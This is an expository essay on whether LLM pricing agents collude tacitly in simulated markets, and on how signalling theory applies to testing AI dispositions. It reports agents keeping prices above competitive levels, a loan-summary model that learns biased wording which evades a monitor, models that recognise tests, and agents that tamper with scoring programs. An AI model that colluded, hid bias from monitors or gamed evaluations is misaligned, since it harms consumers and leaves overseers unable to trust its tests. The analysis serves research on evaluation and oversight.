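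The GPT-4 agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, deleted its insights, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 4% of a monopolist's margin in this market. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

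The researchers deleted the insights in both experiments and used the same runs and periods, so any effect the deletion itself had on prices can't explain the difference of 0.077 between the two kinds of sentence.

### What an inserted reason shows

Changing the plans changes the price, but it is less clear that the agents' reason in the original runs was to avoid a price war. When agents respond to inserted sentences about a price war, this shows that they follow their plans, but not why they usually write such plans. GPT-4 had been trained to follow instructions, and the inserted sentences were close to instructions. Only about one in 370 of the original sentences mentioned a price war, so most prices followed plans that did not mention one.

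Fish and colleagues respond to this last point by suggesting that agents with the first prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing about them. Inserting the worry raised prices by only 0.020 with the first prompt, compared with 0.058 with the second. Their explanation is plausible, but agents that already charged more also had less room to raise their prices.

The agents' worry about cutting prices looks exaggerated. Fish and colleagues estimated how closely an agent's price followed its rival's. With the first prompt, if one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 in the next period. If the first cut was permanent, the estimates imply that the other's price would eventually fall by about 0.02. Two sellers who both charge 1.80 in this market earn 0.327 each per period. A seller that permanently cut its price to 1.70 would earn 0.345, even after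 its rival had come down to 1.78. These estimates are averages, and a large cut might provoke a stronger response. But if they are roughly right, the agents avoided price cuts that would have been profitable. That is compatible with intent, since people also act on mistaken fears.

### Orders not to collude

A merchant who wanted to stay within the law might ask the model whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this, the answer was no. The merchant might also use the prompt to tell the model not to collude.

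*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested such orders in the same market, where competing sellers would charge 1.473 and a monopolist 1.925. The sellers used a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last column shows how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level, averaged over 20 runs.

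| Instruction | Average price | Share of the monopoly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 44% |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 1.782 | 61% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 19% |
| The same, with Wikipedia's account of cartels | 2.068 | 1% |
| Maximise demand | 1.839 | 3% |

The order to avoid collusion raised the average price, but it did not make the agents better at colluding. Two sellers who both charged 1.900 throughout would collect more than 99% of the monopoly gain. These agents collected 19%, so their prices must have varied widely over time or between the two sellers. Judging by the published margins of error, the rise in price is probably real, but the fall in profit could be chance.

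The researchers think the extra text made a small model less rational. The last row of the table supports this, because the model charged more when told to maximise demand than when told to maximise profit, even though raising a price always reduces demand. The agents may also have taken "avoid collusion" to mean that they should ignore their rival, and Baek and colleagues showed that sellers who ignore their rivals can overcharge. It is less likely that the word "collusion" led the model to imitate a cartel, since a direct order to collude produced lower prices and higher profits.

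More capable models obeyed the order. GPT-5.4's average price fell from 1.554 to 1.474, almost exactly the competitive level. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a much larger drop in GPT-5-mini, from 2.312 to 1.044, barely above cost. But GPT-5-mini also charged 1.046 when the prompt told it to care only about immediate profit and did not mention collusion. That price was a mistake, because the best reply to a rival charging 1.046 in this market is about 1.33, which would more than triple the seller's profit for that period. GPT-5-mini may have applied the textbook result that sellers of identical products compete until the price falls to cost. That result does not hold in this market, because some customers stay with the more expensive seller.

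Changing the payoffs might work better than changing the instructions. In Garra's experiments, a warning in the prompt reduced high prices without eliminating them, whereas deducting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Fines had little effect on the small DeepSeek model, whose average price fell from 1.669 to 1.641, but they took only about 4% of its profits. An agent can respond to such deductions without any concept of punishment, because they lower the profits recorded in its history.

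### Sellers that differ

Two copies of one model with the same prompt may coordinate unusually easily, so Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, using a larger version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten runs for each pairing. In the first three rows below, the sellers can see each other's past prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both told to value future profits | 1.80 | 22% |
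| One told to value future profits, the other only current profits | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both told to value only current profits | 1.47 | 0% |
| Both told to value future profits, but only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |

Deterrence would produce this pattern. A seller that considers only current profit isn't deterred by later retaliation, and one that can't see its rival's price can't punish a cut. In a typical run where one seller couldn't see the other's price, that seller kept its own price at 1.60. Its rival wrote that this stability allowed it to win customers by going slightly lower, and settled at 1.55.

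Pairing the large model with a smaller one barely lowered prices, which remained 21% above the competitive level. Pairing it with a Q-learning program lowered prices to between 2% and 8% above the competitive level, and the model and the program never settled on a stable price.

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion weakens as sellers join the market, with prices 11% above the competitive level for four sellers and 3% for five. However, they measure both against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. If the rest of the market stays the same, the competitive price is about 1.33 with four sellers and 1.31 with five, so prices were still about 23% and 15% above the competitive level.

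*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with as little reasoning as each company allowed. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they collected 79% of the monopoly gain, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. When all four used OpenAI's GPT, they earned less than competitive profits, but only because their average price of 2.62 was far above the monopoly price of 2.05 and drove customers away.

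Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Sellers in mixed markets collected 31% of the monopoly gain on average, compared with 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sellers in markets shared by Gemini and Claude collected 92%, while those in markets with one seller of each kind collected 2%. Lee attributes much of this to each model's opening price and when it stopped adjusting. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, and after about thirty periods both rarely changed their prices.

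By then the Gemini sellers seldom retaliated either. When a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, so high prices can evidently last without much punishment. In markets shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The sellers that did most to keep prices high therefore earned less than those that undercut them.

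The agents' notes were a poor guide to which markets had high prices. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude agents in 4%, although the Claude markets were far more collusive. Perhaps DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars more often because they took part in more of them. An investigator who searched the notes for that phrase would still have singled out the DeepSeek agents instead of the more collusive Claude agents.

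### Intent or business writing

An interpretationist, who holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its actions, can make a good case that some of these agents intend to keep prices high. If an agent wants long-run profit and believes that its rival would respond to a price cut, it should charge less when only current profit matters, and more after reading a warning about price wars. Both predictions held in the experiments.

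The agents may only be reproducing business writing, in which warnings about price wars often accompany advice to keep prices up. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether their agents reason about the market or retrieve what they learned in training. The two can overlap, since managers also learn about price wars from what other people have written. The important question is whether the agent can adapt what it has learned to its situation.

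In four of Lee's twenty all-Gemini markets, every seller settled at its opening price of 3.00, and the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. But each seller was earning only about 0.034 per period. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54, or about 0.18 if all three rivals had followed. At least in a cheap model with little opportunity to reason, the agents' stock phrases about cooperation explain this behaviour better than a false belief does, since that belief would have had to survive whatever price changes they made early on.

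The certification study contains two more results that favour the deflationary reading. When the researchers replaced words such as "price" and "profit" with letters, the small DeepSeek model's average price rose to 2.829, close to the ceiling of 2.89. It did almost as badly with no rival in the market, so its skill at setting prices seems to depend on business vocabulary. People also reason better about familiar subjects, so this alone does not rule out beliefs. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity directly, which moved its average price from 1.494 to 1.766. When asked whether the written reasoning showed collusion, the same model gave a probability between 32% and 34% throughout, so something the text did not reveal was affecting the price.

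One further experiment could distinguish between the two readings by extending Fish and colleagues' method with inserted notes in which the familiar phrase does not match the actual consequence. The first note could include a warning of a price war but add that the rival can no longer change its price. The second could omit the phrase but include the fact that the rival will match any cut for the next ten periods. An agent trying to avoid retaliation should undercut after the first note and hold its price after the second, while an agent reproducing business writing would be more likely to do the reverse.

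Researchers could also pair an agent with a seller that visibly never responds, and see whether the agent tries a lower price and stops writing about price wars. Keppo and colleagues' informed seller did something like this when it undercut a rival that stayed at 1.60. Finally, researchers could repeat the test with letters, using a model that can already find a single seller's most profitable price in that form. If two such sellers still kept prices high, and cut them once retaliation became impossible, familiar phrases about price wars could not explain their behaviour.

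## Signalling without a wish to inform

The pricing agents wrote their plans for later copies of themselves. A model's words or behaviour may also work as signals when they reach someone who has to decide whether to trust the model. In the usual account of signalling, a sender acts to influence what an observer believes, but the best-known economic model does not require this intention.

### Schooling that teaches nothing

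In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell how productive job applicants are. Some are worth 1 to the employer and the rest 2. Schooling does not make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive applicants y in money and effort, and the more productive ones only y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* units is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly.

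Schooling below y* earns nothing and schooling above it earns nothing extra, so each applicant has two sensible choices:

| | No schooling | y* units of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive applicant | 1 | 2 − y* |
| More productive applicant | 1 | 2 − y*/2 |

The less productive applicants stay away if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones enrol if it is below 2. If y* is 1.5, for example, the less productive applicants would end up with 0.5 if they enrolled, while the more productive ones end up with 1.25. The employer's belief then proves correct every time, but the arrangement can still be wasteful. If the two groups are the same size, everyone would be better off without schooling, because the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.5.

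This is possible only if the signal is harder for less productive applicants to acquire and applicants can choose whether to acquire it. Spence uses the term "index" for an attribute that people can't alter, such as age. Employers may learn from an index too, but nobody acquires one to get higher pay.

A schooling requirement can also persist even if it doesn't separate the groups. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the employer pays 1.5 to applicants with at least 0.4 units of schooling and 1 to the rest. Meeting the requirement raises pay by 0.5 and costs 0.4 or 0.2, depending on the group, so everyone enrols and the employer can't use schooling to tell the groups apart.

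Spence remarks that an applicant "need not think of himself as signaling". He may enrol only because graduates earn more. Spence's model therefore assumes that applicants foresee wages and respond to them, but not that they want to tell the employer anything.

### Codes that nobody plans

Signals can arise without even that much foresight. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game in which signalling carries no penalty and both players want the same result. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals, A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both win if the act matches the state. The signals have no initial meaning, so two codes always win: A can stand for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse.

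Lewis was thinking of people who understood the game. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied whether much simpler learners could find a code. With Skyrms among them, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, gave the sender an urn for each state, containing one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Each player draws at random from the relevant urn, acts on the draw and puts the ball back. After a win, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn. After a loss, nothing changes. Three rounds might go like this:

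| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | Balls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | Win | An A to the sender's urn 2, a 2 to the receiver's urn A |
| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | Loss | None |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | Win | A B to the sender's urn 1, a 1 to the receiver's urn B |

At first the players win half the time. After these rounds, each urn favours one kind of ball by two to one. The players win if both draw the favoured ball or neither does, so their chance of winning is now 4/9 + 1/9, or about 56%. If the same two wins happen again, their chance rises to 62.5%.

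Argiento and colleagues proved that, when the two states are equally likely, the share of wins approaches 100% with probability 1. Each of the two codes emerges half the time. With more states, *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* proves that the average payoff still rises and levels off, but possibly below the maximum, with one signal used for several states.

The urns work much like reinforcement learning, since a choice becomes more likely after it succeeds. Neither player has to know that the other exists. But the players in Lewis's game never gain by misleading each other, and most of the difficulty with signals comes from senders who could gain by misleading the receiver.

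### Costly signals in animals

A peahen would benefit from knowing which peacocks are healthy, but even a sickly peacock would benefit from looking healthy. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable signal because it is a handicap that a weak male could not bear. He later argued that signals have to be wasteful to be honest. Many biologists accepted this "handicap principle" after 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals evolve if extra display harms weak males more than strong ones. That requirement is Spence's first condition, with reproductive success in place of pay.

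Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists misread Grafen's model. In that model, each male invests as much in display as is efficient for his condition, and waste does not keep him honest. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, went further and proved that honest signallers may lose nothing by signalling, or even benefit from the signal itself.

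Spence's numbers help to explain why. When the higher wage requires a schooling level of 1.5, less productive applicants don't get the schooling, because it would cost them 1.5 and raise their pay by only 1. They still wouldn't get it if the more productive applicants enjoyed school so much that it cost them nothing. The signal is honest because faking it would cost less productive applicants more than they would gain, whatever it costs the others.

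Even the peacock fits Zahavi's account poorly, since Számadó and colleagues cite evidence that males with longer trains take off faster. Their proof shows that honest signalling can be stable once it exists, but they acknowledge that evolution may never reach it.

Signalling does not require a mind. A peacock's train can signal his health without his knowing how healthy he is, provided his health affects the train. In a simulation of microbes, *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* found that lying rarely evolved. Cooperative microbes produced a basic signal without losing any fitness, whereas liars lost fitness by producing it.

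### Deception by function

Some philosophers also define deception without requiring intention. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) define a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause misinformation. In biology, a trait's function is roughly the effect for which selection favoured it. A stick insect looks like a twig because predators overlooked ancestors that looked like twigs. Krstić adds that the state must actually mislead somebody, and *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same approach to people.

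Training can give a model's behaviour a function in this sense. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. Its trainers rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. By the functional definition, this may well be deception, even if the model had only learned a habit.

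One objection is that the definition groups together cases that call for different responses. Smith and colleagues contrast the stick insect with an opossum, which plays dead when threatened, and a poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. All three deceive by function, but only the poker player would change her approach if her opponent became suspicious. Developers who noticed the loan model's bias could probably train it out if it were just a habit, but if the model were reasoning like the poker player, the same training might teach it to hide the bias better.

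A behaviour's function can also be hard to identify. The critical language earned reward partly because it misled the monitor and escaped detection, and partly because the second copy could tell from it what to decide. We cannot tell from the training which effect was its function.

### What a passed test shows

Developers test models to find out about their dispositions, meaning how they tend to behave, including in situations nobody has tested. Suppose 90% of the models that a certain method produces have a good disposition. Good models pass a test 95% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which passes is good is

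(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94.

Now suppose the developers train on the test, and this raises the pass rates to 99% and 98% without changing how many models are good. The probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.90,

which is what the developers believed before they ran the test.

| | Before training on the test | After training on the test |
|---|---|---|
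| Overall pass rate | 90.5% | 98.9% |
| Chance that a model which passes is good | 94% | 90% |
| Chance that a model which fails is good | 47% | 82% |

The overall pass rate has improved, but a pass has lost nearly all its value as evidence. Training made passing answers more likely in all the models, whatever motives they had, if any, and without any model choosing to imitate a good one. The result resembles Spence's requirement of 0.4 units, which everyone met. *Calibrating alignment evals* makes the related point that a 97% pass rate means little unless one knows how sensitive the test is.

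*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that training on a test can still be worthwhile if it improves the models. If training raised the share of good models from 90% to 96%, a model that passed would have a 96% chance of being good, up from the original 94%. But passing the test would add almost nothing to that figure, so developers would need other evidence that the models had improved.

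Pass rates can also converge because models recognise tests. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet certain prompts in ordinary use. The larger and newer models mostly answered no for prompts from a test of honesty, and judged prompts from real users more plausible. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models more likely to treat a prompt as a test. But if bad models behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test, good results are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such tests as filters that provide no information about situations outside the tested range.

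Calling a test result a signal is harmless if the word just means evidence. The term is misleading if it suggests that the model is trying to demonstrate something, or that the burden of passing keeps bad models from doing so. A model bears no such burden. The nearest equivalent to the burden in Spence's theory is the amount of training a model needs before it passes. If bad models needed far more training than good ones, their test results would still differ after a moderate amount. By contrast, a company that publishes its test results is a sender in the ordinary sense, because its managers choose what to publish and expect customers to draw conclusions.

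### Screening a fixed policy

In screening, the side that lacks information sets the terms. Suppose an insurer can't tell careful drivers from careless ones. It offers full cover for $300, or a $150 policy under which the driver pays the first $1,000 of any damage. Careful drivers have a 5% chance of an accident, so the second policy costs them $200 on average, and they buy it. Careless drivers have a 20% chance, so it would cost them $350, and they buy full cover. The drivers reveal what they know about themselves by choosing the policy that is cheaper for them.

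A menu like this would work on a language model only if the model acted on the stated payoffs and if models with good and bad dispositions chose differently. Some models in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game did act on stated payoffs, but that does not mean good and bad models would choose differently. A test requires only that good and bad models behave differently. Testers can also run a fixed policy thousands of times without it learning between attempts.

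Developers get more from a test if they keep it out of training, according to *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. In its example, 10% of models are good, and the test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If developers discard every model that fails and train another by a method picked at random, half of the models that pass will be good, because good models that pass and bad models that pass each make up 9% of all models trained. If they train on the test instead, the share of good models probably stays near 10%, assuming a bad model needs only a slight change to pass.

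The post compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence on it and waits on the next corner, so people who speak no French can look up the translation on the way.

Alice's method is expensive when each candidate is a new model. In the example, 18% of models pass, so developers would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. They would also be tempted to use each failure to decide how to train the next model. This is a slow way of training on the test, and the more often they do it, the closer their method gets to Bob's.

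Whether repeating a test helps depends on whether each model's results vary between attempts. In the earlier example, 90% of models were good, and bad ones passed half the time. If each bad model passes a random half of its attempts, and good models also fail at random, a model that passes three times in a row has about a 98% probability of being good. If instead half of the bad models always pass and the other half always fail, and good models are just as consistent, the probability stays at 94% however often the testers repeat the test, so they need a different one.

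### Cheap talk

A model can also describe itself as honest. Whether or not its words have meaning in the full sense, this is no harder for a bad model than for a good one, so Spence's first condition fails. Economists call messages that are free to send and nobody can verify cheap talk. Such messages can still be informative if the sender and the receiver want similar things.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how informative a sender's messages can be when the sender and receiver want different outcomes. In their standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose that number, but the sender wants the receiver to choose a number higher by a fixed amount, say 0.12. If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender who saw 0.50 would report 0.62, so exact reports are not credible.

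Rough messages can be credible. The most informative credible arrangement has two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26", and the receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 would like the receiver to choose 0.38, which is halfway between those two responses, so no sender on either side of 0.26 gains by sending the wrong message. When b is only 0.01, seven messages are possible.

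Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave the sender's part to eight language models. The models generally reported the number plus b instead of using rough categories. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows, excluding one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many intervals to use, the reasoning models gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, so at least some of them could have followed the theory.

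Whether these reports were honest depends on who reads them. The researchers' receiver was a program that had learned from the data to subtract b, so it recovered the truth and the sender gained nothing by exaggerating. A user who took the number as true would have made the choice the sender wanted. A sender that adjusted for the program's subtraction could have got that same choice from it by adding 2b, but the models did not.

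Messages between language models can change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with information. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds each. Without messages, the models switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each model could first send a non-binding sentence, the rate fell to 18.9%, although the payoffs were the same. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 83 for another.

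Switching also fell in a game called Harmony, where one action is better whatever the other player does. The information in a message therefore shouldn't affect a player's choice. But a message may still reduce switching by adding text that makes one action more probable.

In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), two cooperative agents that exchanged messages in ordinary language cooperated at least 98% of the time in single-round games. When one agent was selfish, the rate fell to between 27% and 51% in three of the four games. A pair in which one agent always cooperates and the other never does would score 50%, so there is little sign that the messages persuaded the selfish agents to cooperate. Cheap-talk theory predicts this result when interests conflict.

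Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that nine models departed from publicly announced actions in 56.6% of cases. The researchers call this lying, but they had assigned the announcements, and no model had made a promise of its own. They tested every combination of announcements, so a model that ignored its announcement would have departed from it about half the time in games with two actions and about five times in six in games with six. Most of the models gave no sign in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise, which fits inattention better than deceit.

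A model's statements about its own disposition are weak evidence for similar reasons. Developers train assistants to describe themselves as helpful and honest, so good and bad models are likely to answer a question such as "Are you aligned?" in much the same way. An admission can be more informative if training favours flattering answers, just as failing the test in the earlier example lowered the chance that a model was good from 90% to 82%, while passing it barely changed the odds. *Misalignment classifiers* notes that some agents that tampered with scoring programs could report afterwards that they had broken the rules.
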